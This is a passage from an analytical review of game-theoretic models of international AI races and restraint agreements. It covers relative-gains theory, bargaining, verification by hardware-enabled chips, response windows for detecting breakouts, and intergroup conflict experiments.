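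A higher k also makes restraint harder, because a state needs more trust that the other will restrain. In this example, restraint is the better choice only if the probability that the other state will restrain is at least 0.5 + k. A state that ignores the gap (k = 0) needs that probability to be at least 50%, while a state with a k of 0.3 needs at least 80%.

The choice also depends on how dangerous racing is. If a lone racer got 0 and the other state got −1, k would have to exceed 4 before a state preferred racing alone to joint restraint. Two governments with the same k could therefore choose differently if one thinks an AI disaster is more likely.

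Lieshout accepts that states are sensitive to gaps in gains, but finds that Grieco's formula allows more cooperation than his verbal description of states does. He considers a deal that gives one state 25 and its partner 60. By the verbal description, the first state refuses because its partner gains 35 more. But if k, the sensitivity to gaps, is 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, and the state accepts because the result is positive.

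Lieshout also objects that Grieco ignores what happens if there is no deal. A state that faces certain destruction by a common enemy will welcome an ally, even if the ally gains far more from the alliance. A government might likewise accept terms that favoured its rival if it expected an AI race to end in disaster, but it would have little reason to if it thought the danger remote.

### Two leading powers or five

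Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, agrees with Grieco that in a world of two states, concern about relative gains obstructs cooperation and gives a good reason to treat anarchy as a prisoner's dilemma. But Snidal finds that this concern matters much less if the states' absolute payoffs do not already form a prisoner's dilemma, and less still when more than two states compete.

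A simplified version of the reasoning, using Lieshout's deal, shows why the number of competitors matters. Suppose a state compares its gain with the average gain of its competitors, and k is 1. If its partner is its only competitor, the state is 35 behind, so its utility is 25 − 35 = −10 and it refuses. If there is also a third state, which gains nothing from the deal, the competitors' average falls to 30, the state is only 5 behind, and its utility is 20. With five states, three of them outside the deal, the average is 15, the state is 10 ahead, and its utility is 35. The partner still gains more than the state does, but the state improves its position relative to the other three. If it refused, its partner might offer the same deal to one of them.

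Grieco and Snidal debated the result in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993). Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. Snidal responded with a further proof, meant to show that even without those assumptions, the effect weakens as the number of states grows.

The simplified example has its own weakness, since it counts every competitor equally. If the United States government fears China's progress in AI but not Britain's or Japan's, it has only one competitor, and the two-state result would apply even in a world of five AI powers.

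Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, argues that the analysis of growing numbers of states rests on two inaccurate assumptions. The first is that states compare absolute gains, when they compare percentage gains. Suppose a leader has capabilities of 100, a follower has 50, and an agreement adds 10 to each. The gap is still 50, but the follower has grown by 20% and the leader by only 10%, so the leader's advantage has fallen from 2:1 to about 1.8:1. Mosher's second correction is that the number of states now increases when an existing state breaks up, as the Soviet Union did, which changes the size of the competitors as well as their number. With both corrections, relative gains can still inhibit cooperation under many conditions.

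Mosher's point about percentages applies to AI. A treaty that allowed the United States and China the same amount of additional computing power would narrow the proportional lead of whichever country started with more. His point about break-up applies less well, because a third or fourth AI power would probably emerge by catching up, which would not shrink the existing powers.

These arguments imply that relative gains are a serious obstacle to cooperation if there are two leading AI powers. If there are five of similar strength, Snidal's result implies that each should worry less about an unequal bargain with any one of the others, though Grieco and Mosher give reasons to doubt that they would worry much less.

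But Snidal's reasoning suits trade deals better than restraint. In the example above, outsiders gain nothing from the deal, so both partners improve their position relative to them. AI restraint also benefits outsiders, who do not have to restrain themselves. In the ten-state example with no transfer of position, four members got 0.5 each and six outsiders got 4 each. A member's nine competitors get 2.83 on average, so a member with a k above about 0.21 would rather have no agreement. Additional rivals therefore make the problem worse for restraint unless the agreement includes them.

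A project description on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, makes the related claim that Snidal's conclusions are wrong for public goods when many states care about both relative and absolute gains. The description refers to the applicant's own master's dissertation, so the claim carries little weight by itself, but it agrees with the arithmetic here.

### When a rival can afford to use force

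Grieco's k describes what a state wants. Robert Powell proposed in 1991 that states want only to do well for themselves, but worry about a rival's larger gain when the rival could profitably turn it into force. In his model, that depends mainly on the cost of fighting.

Suppose states A and B divide territory worth 100 equally, and each would have an even chance of winning a war for all of it. A deal would give A 25 and B 60, and B's greater wealth would raise its chance of winning to 70%. If war would do 30 in damage to each side, B can expect 70 − 30 = 40 from attacking, which is less than the 50 it already holds. B does not attack, and A ends up with 50 + 25 = 75. If war would do only 10 in damage to each side, B can expect 60 and attacks. A can then expect 25 + 30 − 10 = 45, which is less than the 50 it would have kept without the deal. A therefore accepts the deal when war would do more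 damage and refuses it when war would do less, although it cares only about its own payoff in both cases.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, describes this as a commitment problem. It blocks an agreement only if B cannot credibly promise not to exploit its gains later and the two states cannot divide the gains in a way that preserves their relative power. If A and B could split the 85 evenly, A would have less to fear. Fearon complains that advocates of the relative-gains argument have not explained why states could not do this. But he also finds that tit-for-tat retaliation, the usual remedy, can fail here because a state that has lost ground may no longer be able to retaliate effectively.

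Nuclear weapons would make war between the leading AI powers extremely destructive. By Powell's reasoning, a modest lead in AI should not prevent them from cooperating, even if it made one of them much richer. A lead that enabled one state to find and destroy the other's missiles would be different, because it would reduce the expected retaliation enough for that state to use or threaten force. Any judgment of how much relative gains in AI matter therefore depends heavily on the evidence about what an AI lead can do.

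In the exchange with Powell and Snidal, Grieco replied that the model is constructive but ignores other important reasons states care about relative gains. Economic pressure may be one of them. A state that controlled the supply of advanced AI could extract concessions by threatening to cut off access, at much less risk than going to war. High costs of fighting would do little to protect its customers from such threats.

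### Attack, defence and the security dilemma

Even states that don't plan to use force can fall into a security dilemma. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, used the prisoner's dilemma to argue that states are more likely to cooperate when they lose little by being exploited and gain little by exploiting others. He argued that cooperation is also more likely when it is valuable to both sides, when its failure would be very harmful, and when each side expects the other to cooperate. In the two-state table, raising k increases both the loss from being exploited and the gain from exploiting the other state.

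Jervis then considered two features of military technology: whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether states can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. If defence has the advantage, a state can make itself safe without being able to conquer its neighbours, and a small lead in arms does not endanger them much. If attack does, each state has reason to arm early and perhaps to strike first. If states can tell defensive measures from offensive ones, a peaceful state can show that it means no harm by buying fortifications instead of tanks. The danger is greatest when attack has the advantage and states cannot tell the two kinds of measure apart.

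It is hard to say whether AI favours attack or defence. In cyber operations, an attacker needs to find only one flaw in a system, while a defender has to fix all the serious ones. AI that finds flaws quickly could therefore favour attack, particularly against power grids and other old systems that are slow to repair. But the owner of a program can use the same AI to look for flaws before release, with full access to the code. The defender may well benefit more when two states have similar AI, but a state with much better AI may find flaws that the other cannot. The size of the lead could therefore decide whether attack or defence has the advantage.

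It is easier to argue that AI does badly on Jervis's other test. A data centre that trains a model for office work looks much like one that trains a model for military planning, and the same model might do both. Safety research is not always a clear signal either. Blomquist and colleagues noted that interpretability work can also help to build more powerful systems. Inspectors can tell a fortress from a tank, but they may have to test a general-purpose model to find out what it is for.

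A limit on the scale of AI development avoids some of this difficulty. If a treaty banned all training runs above a certain size, inspectors would need to know how much computing power each state had and whether the state was using it, but not the purpose of each run. How reliably states could tell restraint from hidden development would depend on how easily large data centres could be hidden. AI may therefore create a severe security dilemma when states judge each other's intentions by the systems they build, but a milder one when they agree on limits that outsiders can measure.

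### Fear or ambition

A security dilemma requires states that would be content with the status quo if they could be sure of keeping it. If one state wants to dominate the others, the others are right to feel threatened, and reassuring that state will not help. People often describe AI competition as a security dilemma without establishing that the competing states would be content with the status quo.

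Although Grieco called states defensive, his formula adds to a state's utility when it is ahead as well as subtracting when it is behind. If states mind only being behind, a lone racer in the two-state example gets 3 however large k is, while joint restraint gives each state 4, so the game never becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Restraint still requires a lot of trust, however. A state must be at least 75% sure that the other will restrain if k is 1, and about 88% sure if k is 3.

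Reassurance can work between two states of this kind. A state that also enjoys being ahead, with a k above 0.5 in Grieco's formula, would race even if it were certain its rival would hold back. The two kinds of state behave identically during a race but would act differently if the rival credibly stopped.

A state may also race because it is unsure what kind of rival it faces. A fearful state with a k of 3 will race if it thinks there is a one-in-five chance that its rival seeks dominance, since it can then be at most 80% sure that the rival will restrain itself. Two governments could therefore race even if neither wants to dominate the other.

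Realists disagree about how common ambition is. Offensive realists think that states can never be sure of one another's intentions and therefore seek as much power as they can get. Charles Glaser identifies John Mearsheimer's *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* as the fullest statement of that position. Glaser himself takes the defensive side. In an article subtitled "Cooperation as Self-Help", he argued that realism, properly understood, predicts cooperation under some conditions. If the offensive realists are right, distinguishing fear from ambition has little practical value, because both lead to the same policies.

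Governments' public positions are weak evidence of their motives. A country behind in AI may propose a pause because it fears a disaster or because it wants time to catch up. A country that is ahead may speak of winning because it wants to dominate or because it thinks losing would be dangerous. Willingness to accept inspection is better evidence, since inspection is less of a burden for a state that plans to comply than for one that plans to cheat. But refusing inspection does not prove ambition. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger 2024) points out that a state that proves its compliance may make itself more vulnerable to espionage.

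An agreement with an ambitious state is still possible if that state doubts that it can win. Suppose it values dominance enough to get 6 from racing alone. It would still get only 2 if its rival quickly joined the race, compared with 4 from joint restraint. It would keep to an agreement if it expected its rival to detect a breakout and respond before the breakout had achieved much. Monitoring and the ability to resume development quickly therefore matter more than they would between two states that only feared each other. A government also does not need to know its rival's motives before negotiating, as long as it seeks terms that would work if the rival were ambitious.

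### Bargaining over the terms

Two states that would both gain from restraint still have to agree on its form. A country with efficient developers would prefer a cap on the number of advanced chips, while a country with a large stock of chips would prefer a cap on model capability. Fearon argues that in nearly every problem of international cooperation, states first bargain over which agreement to adopt and then have to enforce it. He criticises scholars who ask whether an issue is a coordination problem or a prisoner's dilemma, because it is usually both.

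The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) makes a related distinction between what states divide and the dividend, meaning the benefits that follow from having an agreement. When two states divide a dollar or a piece of territory, a better deal for one is always a worse deal for the other. For AI restraint, the dividend would be the lower risk of disaster, and what the states divide would be the number of chips each may keep.

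In Fearon's model, two states can adopt either of two agreements. Both prefer either agreement to none, but they disagree about which is better. Each holds out, hoping the other will give in, and both are worse off until one does. Once they agree, each can gain by cheating until the other detects it, after which cooperation ends for good.

A long future makes the agreement easier to enforce, because a state that cheats loses many years of cooperation. But it also makes holding out more attractive, because the winner enjoys better terms for many years. The table shows the results of Fearon's formulas for illustrative numbers. Cooperation is worth 1 a year in total, each state loses 0.5 a year without an agreement, and a state that cheats gets 1.5 a year until it is caught. The discount rate measures how quickly a payoff loses value with delay, so a low rate means the future matters a great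 deal.

| Yearly discount rate | How the available agreements split the 1 | Longest detection time at which states still comply | Expected wait for an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 and 0.4 | 6.0 years | 1.1 years |
| 2% | 0.6 and 0.4 | 29.9 years | 5.6 years |
| 10% | 0.9 and 0.1 | 3.6 years | 6.7 years |
| 2% | 0.9 and 0.1 | 17.8 years | 33.3 years |

The waiting times apply when neither state concedes at once. Cutting the discount rate from 10% to 2% lets an agreement tolerate detection times five times as long, but it also makes the expected wait for a deal five times as long. Unequal terms make both bargaining and enforcement harder, because the states have more at stake in who concedes and the one with the worse terms has more reason to cheat afterwards. A larger gain from cheating would shorten the tolerable detection times, as stronger rivalry did in the ten-state example.

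The evidence for Fearon's prediction is limited. He points to territorial disputes such as the one between Russia and Japan over the Kuril Islands, where both sides expect any settlement to last and have endured a harmful stalemate for decades. By contrast, states often reach short-term agreements quickly, for example to stabilise a currency. Fearon acknowledges that these are only broad comparisons, since nobody can measure a government's discount rate directly. Civil wars also fit the pattern, but he notes that they drag on partly because neither side can commit to a settlement.

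If he is right, states might find it easier to agree on a two-year pause than on a permanent regime for AI, since less would depend on the terms. The difference would be smaller if they expected the pause's terms to carry over into later ones. A short pause would also be worth less to states that think AI will remain dangerous for decades.

In another version of the model, each state knows how much it loses each year without an agreement but can only guess how much the other loses. The state that loses less holds out longer and tends to get better terms. With a discount rate of 10% and losses that range from 1 to 2 a year, a state that loses 1.1 is prepared to hold out for about 17 years, while one that loses 1.9 gives up after about six months. A government therefore has a reason to appear less worried about AI than it is. Weisiger describes the same incentive in nuclear arms control, where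 officials in Washington, Beijing and Moscow have to worry that if they seem eager to negotiate, they will face demands for concessions elsewhere. He suggests that pressure from other states and international organisations can help a little, because then no single power has to take the lead.

Weisiger also thinks leaders of the major powers have shown little interest in arms control because they do not see enough harm in failing to agree. During the Cold War, leaders did not fully grasp the danger of nuclear war until the Cuban Missile Crisis. In Fearon's terms, a frightening AI incident might shorten the bargaining by making the lack of an agreement look worse. But Weisiger warns that a crisis can have the opposite effect if one side concludes that brinkmanship works.

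Fearon adds that states have no reason to bargain seriously over an agreement they expect to be unenforceable. Governments could therefore share a large interest in AI restraint and still not negotiate seriously over it, if they doubted that they could detect cheating.

When more than two states negotiate, a state that holds out risks the others reaching an agreement without it. Fearon cites the talks on the Single European Act in the 1980s, when France and Germany pressured Britain by threatening to form a free trade area between themselves. This kind of threat works only against states that the others can do without. It might bring a minor AI power into a restraint agreement, but it would have little effect on the United States or China, because neither could expect much from an agreement that left the other free to race.

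## Models of an AI race between states

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), gave the first formal account of how a race to superintelligence could erode safety. In its model, competing teams choose how much safety to give up for speed, and the winner may cause a disaster that harms everyone. Hostility between the teams raises the risk. Less obviously, knowing a lot about one another's progress also raises it. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager (2024) asked how the risk depends on what states know about one another's capabilities and on how decisive victory would be.

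Both papers concentrate on how carefully competitors race, but restraint depends on whether a state would do better to hold back at all. Researchers who have since modelled that choice disagree, mostly because they make different assumptions about how much a lead is worth and how a catastrophe would happen.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Gan assumes that, without monitoring, states face a prisoner's dilemma. In the main example, a state's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it races alone and 0.6 if it pauses alone. Gan chose this ordering rather than deriving it from evidence. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes a similar temptation among companies. A firm can deploy AI agents whose work nobody has checked and keep the profits, while the whole economy bears the hidden risk. Deployment is therefore rational for each firm even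 as the shared risk grows.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race by arguing from the assumptions used to justify racing. These are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. Under these assumptions, they argue, a rival has reason to attack the leading project's data centres before the project succeeds. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it, if that state lost control of it. Even if the state kept control, the system would give a few people enough power to overrule the country's courts and legislature, so a democracy that won the race might lose its institutions.

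Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would rather not build superintelligence if it believes that its rival will not build it either. They call this a trust dilemma, also known as an assurance game. They think that verification could work even if it were far from perfect, because a race is so much worse than joint restraint.

An example from Katzke and Futerman suggests how dangerous a race has to be for states to hold back. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It goes ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. By the same reasoning, it would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure that China would too. If the dangers of war and domestic takeover raised the total chance of ruin from 10% to 50%, it would need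 to be only 50% sure. They are right that even a mild preference for joint restraint makes this an assurance game, but when the preference is mild, each state has to be nearly certain that the other will hold back before it does the same.

Their argument also omits the possibility that a lead could be very valuable without being decisive. A rival would then have less reason to start a war over it, but each state would still be tempted to get ahead.

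### Weighing the prize against the danger

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, covers that middle ground. Despite its title, it allows for either game. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Two countries choose at the same time between careful development and accelerated development, which gives less priority to reducing risks. The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the harm from loss of control, misuse or war.

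Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if that gain is more than c, and an assurance game if it is less. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so the gain is 0.25 × 8 = 2. A country's expected payoffs are then as follows.

| | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
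| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| It is careful while its rival accelerates | 3 | 1 |

When the loss c is 1, accelerating is better whatever the rival does. When c is 3, being careful is better only if a country is at least 67% sure that its rival will be careful too. That threshold is the gain of 2 divided by the loss of 3. If c were 10, the country would need to be only 20% sure.

A country never does better by being careful when its rival accelerates, however large c is. Under the weakest-link rule, one accelerating country is enough to impose the whole loss on both, so the other can't make itself safer by being careful and might as well improve its chance of being first. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the result could change if a second accelerating country added to the risk.

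They also consider what happens if the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. In every round without AGI, both collect interim returns on the AI they have built so far. Suppose c is 1, and a country earns 1 a round if both are careful, 1.5 if it accelerates alone and 0.5 if both accelerate. Each threatens to accelerate in every later round if the other ever does. With these numbers, their formula implies that the threat keeps both careful only while AGI has less than a 50% chance of arriving in each round. Above that, AGI is likely to arrive too soon for the punishment to outweigh the gain from accelerating alone. Cooperation is therefore hardest to sustain when AGI seems close, which may also be when governments take the danger most seriously.

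### Leaders, laggards and the cost of losing control

Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same chances and payoffs. Roussel and colleagues allow one state to be ahead. Each state either races or pauses, and the outcome depends on four quantities:

- The capability gap determines the leader's chance of winning.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where a state that loses safely does as well as the winner, to 1, where it gets nothing.
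- The cost of losing control of superintelligence, C, is measured against the value of a safe win, so a C of 2 means that the disaster is twice as bad as winning is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, reflects doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence. The higher it is, the less a lead or extra speed improves a state's chances.

Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, while a state that pauses and wins has none. The 15% is plausible given the surveys of AI researchers they based it on, in which between 38% and 51% of respondents gave disasters of this scale at least a 10% chance.

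They find four possible situations, which they call worlds. In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, the states play an assurance game. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. In Safe Harmony, both pause. The table applies their formulas to illustrative cases. The first column is the leader's chance of winning when both states make the same choice.

| Leader's chance | W | σ | Both race if C is below | Between the two limits | Both pause if C is above |
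|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | Trust | 8.9 |
| 73% | 1 | 0.1 | 2.8 | Trust | 4.3 |
| 88% | 1 | 0.1 | 1.4 | Subversion | 3.6 |
| 50% | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | Trust | 5.9 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Trust | 2.2 |

A higher C moves the states away from a race. So does a smaller winner's advantage, because the states then have less to gain by cutting corners. Greater uncertainty also has this effect, because it makes speed less valuable. When σ is 0.1, a state that races against an equal rival that has paused raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. When σ is 0.2, its chance rises only to 68%.

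The capability gap has a more complicated effect. A leader with an 88% chance of winning has little to gain from racing and will pause once C exceeds 1.4, even if the laggard races. The laggard keeps racing until C reaches 3.6, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Under Roussel and colleagues' formulas, both states race up to a C of 2.8 when the leader has a 73% chance of winning, but only up to 1.6 when they are equal. This does not fully support their claim that a mutual race prevails when states are evenly matched.

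In this model, unlike that of Abraham and colleagues, a state will pause even if its rival races, provided C is high enough. This is because the danger comes only from the state that wins, and a state that pauses against an equal rival still has an 18% chance of winning, and of doing so safely. That chance fits a state that develops slowly and carefully, but a state that really stopped would have almost no chance of winning and would lose most of its reason to pause against a racing rival.

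The assumed 15% risk determines both the danger of racing and the speed that a state gains by racing. If the risk were 30%, two equal states with a W of 1 and a σ of 0.1 would be in Trust from a C of 0.6 to about 21. The greater danger would make joint restraint easier to reach, but the greater speed would make it much harder for either state to pause alone.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. This evidence suggests growing concern, but it doesn't show whether governments consider losing control one, three or nine times as bad as winning would be good.

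### Which agreement gives a defector least

The temptation to break an agreement depends partly on how the agreement works. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers agreements based on AI chips with a secure processor that can either prove what the chip has done or block forbidden uses. Two states have an agreement worth 1 to each. If one defects, the other follows as soon as it finds out, and the race that results is worth U to the winner and 0 to the loser. A catastrophe is also worth 0 to both. If p is the probability of catastrophe and w is the first defector's chance of winning, defection does not pay as long as

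U(1 − p)w < 1.

If U is 1.5 and p is 10%, a state would defect only if it had at least a 74% chance of winning. If U is 2, a 56% chance is enough, so almost any head start would tempt it. If p is high enough, no head start makes defection worthwhile. The paper puts this threshold at 1/U, but its own inequality implies 1 − 1/U, which is a third when U is 1.5.

The paper acknowledges that treating defeat by a rival as equal to catastrophe makes agreements look more stable than they are, since most governments would rather lose to other people than to an AI. If losing were worth 0.5, with U at 1.5 and p at 10%, a state would defect once its chance of winning exceeded 61%, rather than 74%.

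When the chips only report what each side is doing, a state can cheat at any time, but its rival can respond quickly because the rival's chips are unrestricted too. The defector's chance of winning stays close to 50%. But both sides then have large amounts of computing power ready for forbidden training, and the race could be sudden and dangerous.

When the chips block forbidden uses, cheating is much harder, but a state that gets around the block competes against a rival that is still bound by it. If tampering meant opening each chip by hand, the advantage would build up slowly. A software flaw might free a huge number of chips at once and push the defector's chance of winning well above 74%. Successful cheating is therefore rarer under an agreement that blocks forbidden uses than under one that only reports them, but it gives the defector a larger advantage. Blocking also needs penalties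 for failed attempts, because a state that risked nothing by trying would have good reason to keep looking for a flaw.

### The response window

Gan measures how long a state has to respond to a breakout and what that time is worth. If a state's secret advance is discovered in time, its rival restarts, and the state's payoff falls from 3.2 to 1.0. Complying yields 2.5, so a 32% chance of discovery in time is enough to deter a secret advance. With that much monitoring, joint restraint becomes stable, though a race remains stable too. This makes Gan's prisoner's dilemma close to an assurance game, so part of the dispute over which game states are playing depends on whether such monitoring is available.

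Discovery is in time if it comes within the response window, which depends on how fast the other side can catch up. In the main example, the follower is six months behind and advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, by picking up what the leader has learned. After the leader halts, the follower has less left to learn from it as the gap closes, so its progress slows. If diffusion initially accounts for four-fifths of the follower's progress, and growth in computing power is ignored, the follower moves at 60% of its original speed once it has closed half the gap, and at 20% by the end, when it relies on its own research. It therefore takes 12 months to draw level instead of six.

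The 12 months are an input to the model. Gan took both the six-month lag and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has proposed a five-year pause by the United States and China. He then inferred that diffusion must supply about 81% of the follower's initial progress, a share nobody has measured.

Chips keep accumulating during a pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a secret project that starts later has more of it and takes less time to catch up, even if the visible gap between the two sides has not changed. This leaves less time to respond, so the states have to pay for more frequent monitoring to keep the same chance of discovering the project.

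| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Cost of enough monitoring | What a state gets after paying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0 to each state, so states will pay for monitoring only while cooperation leaves them with more than 1.0. It stops doing so at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months. If restarting development after a discovery takes one month, this point comes earlier, at month 14.8, and if it takes two, at month 10.9. It also comes at month 10.9 if computing power doubles every three months instead of six.

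An agreement can also last longer, until month 25.5, if both sides commit to the same amount of safety research and verify it, because this makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable. If monitoring costs half as much and nothing else changes, cooperation holds until month 31.8. By then, too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a secret project to catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the states never reach an agreement.

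This kind of deterrence offers limited protection. A 32% chance of discovery in time makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A government worried about miscalculation or a reckless rival would want far more monitoring than the model requires.

### More equal rivals

Gan finds that agreements are harder to sustain between rivals that are more alike. A follower that does more of its own research depends less on diffusion, so it slows down less as it approaches a halted leader. If diffusion supplied 41% of the follower's initial progress instead of 81%, it would catch up in 7.6 months, and cooperation would last only until month 2.5. A follower that had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months without any diffusion. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring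 as in the main example. The two states could not agree at the original price of monitoring, but they could at half that price.

If the two sides have equal capability, a secret project takes the lead immediately. Whether they can cooperate then depends on how big a lead must be to be decisive, which Gan measures in months of progress at full speed from the start of the race. If six months' worth is decisive, no agreement is possible. If it takes nine, cooperation can last until month 5.7, and if it takes 12, until month 12.4.

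The limit also depends on how the states expect a race to end. In the main example, each expects to get half the control of the future if they race. If the leader expected 55% instead, the limit would fall from month 18.9 to month 10.8, and if it expected 60%, the limit would fall to month 2.9. The follower would gain less from an agreement that preserved the leader's advantage and would be more tempted to break it. A treaty with better terms for the follower might therefore last longer.

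Equality thus makes Gan's agreements more fragile, while a moderate gap makes a race more likely than equality does in the formulas of Roussel and colleagues. The results differ because Gan considers how quickly a cheat can get ahead, and Roussel and colleagues consider how much a laggard gains by taking risks. A laggard may well be the state most tempted to cheat, even though a breakout by an equal leaves its rival less time to respond than a breakout by a laggard would.

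### How far the dates depend on the assumptions

The dates in Gan's examples follow from chosen inputs and do not estimate how long a treaty would last. One influential input is the assumption that a state loses its strategic position once its rival overtakes it. Even if the follower broke out at the start of a 36-month pause and went undetected throughout, the leader would restart on schedule and still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. A breakout is therefore worth attempting only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a state could use it to coerce its rival before either built such AI.

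In the model, cooperation can fail because a race is too dangerous or because it is not dangerous enough. The main example puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% if both states cooperate and 40% if they race. The scenario that supplies the model's other numbers is much harsher, with an 80% chance of catastrophe if the states race from the start of the pause. At that risk, the leader would rather stay paused than restart in response to a breakout, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. After 6.1 months, safety research has lowered the risk enough to make the threat credible, and cooperation is possible until month 10.4. If a race carries a 28% risk instead, the threat is credible from the beginning, but cooperation is worth so little that the states stop paying for monitoring almost at once.

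The benefit of restraint also depends heavily on an assumption about what happens after one side finishes. If the first to finish can end the danger from the other side's AI, a joint 24-month pause cuts the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 7%. If the other side carries on to the end, the same pause cuts the risk only from 99% to 79%. Neither a pause nor an agreement guarantees that the winner can make everyone safe.

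On the more optimistic assumption, a leader that paused alone for 12 months and continued its safety research would lower the risk to 29%, compared with 27% for a joint pause of the same length. For the first year, an agreement adds very little safety beyond what the leader could achieve alone. It matters because it lets the leader pause for longer without being overtaken.

### Two players and unmeasured payoffs

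Katzke and Futerman, Abraham and colleagues, Roussel and colleagues, and Gan all consider only two states, as does the analysis of chip-based agreements, so none of these analyses can be used to determine how many states an agreement needs. Based on the 2016 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, Roussel and colleagues expect that additional states would make a pause rational in fewer cases.

Extending the example from Abraham and colleagues suggests that adding rivals could make defection more or less tempting. Suppose that accelerating triples a country's odds of beating each careful rival to AGI, as it does when x is 0.25. A lone accelerator's expected prize then rises by 2 with two countries and by 2.1 with three, but by only 1.2 with ten, because all ten compete for a single prize. In the ten-state example with a transfer of d, more rivals made defection more tempting because the defector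 gained position over each of them separately. The effect of adding rivals therefore depends on whether an AI lead is more like winning a contest or more like gaining leverage over each rival.

The models also differ on how many states a coalition needs. Abraham and colleagues' model uses a weakest-link rule, so an agreement achieves nothing unless it includes every country able to build AGI. In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state that restrains itself lowers the chance that a reckless state wins, so a partial coalition can be useful, particularly if it includes the leading state.

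All these results depend on payoffs that nobody has measured. Gan says no evidence guides the values he assigns to survival and strategic control. The chip paper sets the value of winning at 1.5, a compromise between assuming that states want as much territory and as many resources as possible and assuming that they mostly want to keep what they have. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two equal states that agree on everything else would both race if they put the cost of losing control at 1, but would be in an assurance game if they put it at 3.

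## Experiments and surveys on gaining less than a rival

The race models leave open how much weight people give to a rival's gains, a weight Grieco called k. Psychologists have studied this in games that small groups play for money, and political scientists have surveyed Americans about trade deals. Most participants were students or ordinary citizens, so the results are better evidence of what voters would accept than of how governments decide.

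### Helping one's own group or harming the other

People who make sacrifices for their group in a conflict may want to help the group, hurt its rival, or both. In most contests the same act does both, so it doesn't reveal the motive. Psychologists designed a two-group game, the intergroup prisoner's dilemma–maximizing difference game, to separate these motives. Each player gets some money and can keep it or contribute it to one of two pools. One pool benefits only the player's own group. The second gives the group the same benefit but also takes money from the rival group. Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, added a version in which players choose between helping only their own group and helping both.

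Suppose each group has three players and a token is worth 2 to a player who keeps it. If the player contributes the token instead, each person it helps gains 1 and each person it harms loses 1.

| What a player does with one token | Own group gets | Other group gets | Own group's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Helps own group only | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Helps own group and harms the other | 3 | −3 | 6 |
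| Helps both groups | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Contributing to either pool costs a player 1. A player who is willing to pay that and cares at all about the lead should choose the pool that harms the other group, because this doubles the lead at no extra cost. In the first experiment with this game, however, players contributed almost exclusively to the harmless pool. They apparently wanted their group to do well but cared little about its lead.

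In a later experiment, pairs of three-person groups played the game repeatedly, half of the pairs after a peaceful phase and half after a phase of heightened conflict. Giving players a way to help their own group without harming the other significantly reduced conflict between the groups. Some of the apparent hostility in simpler games may therefore arise because players have no other way to help their side. Likewise, voters who support an AI race may mainly want the medicines and jobs they expect from it. If so, they would object less to an agreement that allowed AI to be used for these purposes, as Scher and colleagues' proposal would.

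Groups put together for an experiment have little reason to dislike each other, so Weisel and Böhm ran the game with fans of football clubs and supporters of political parties, whose rivalries are real. In experiments that let players help both groups, hostility plays a major role when players can express it by withholding help.

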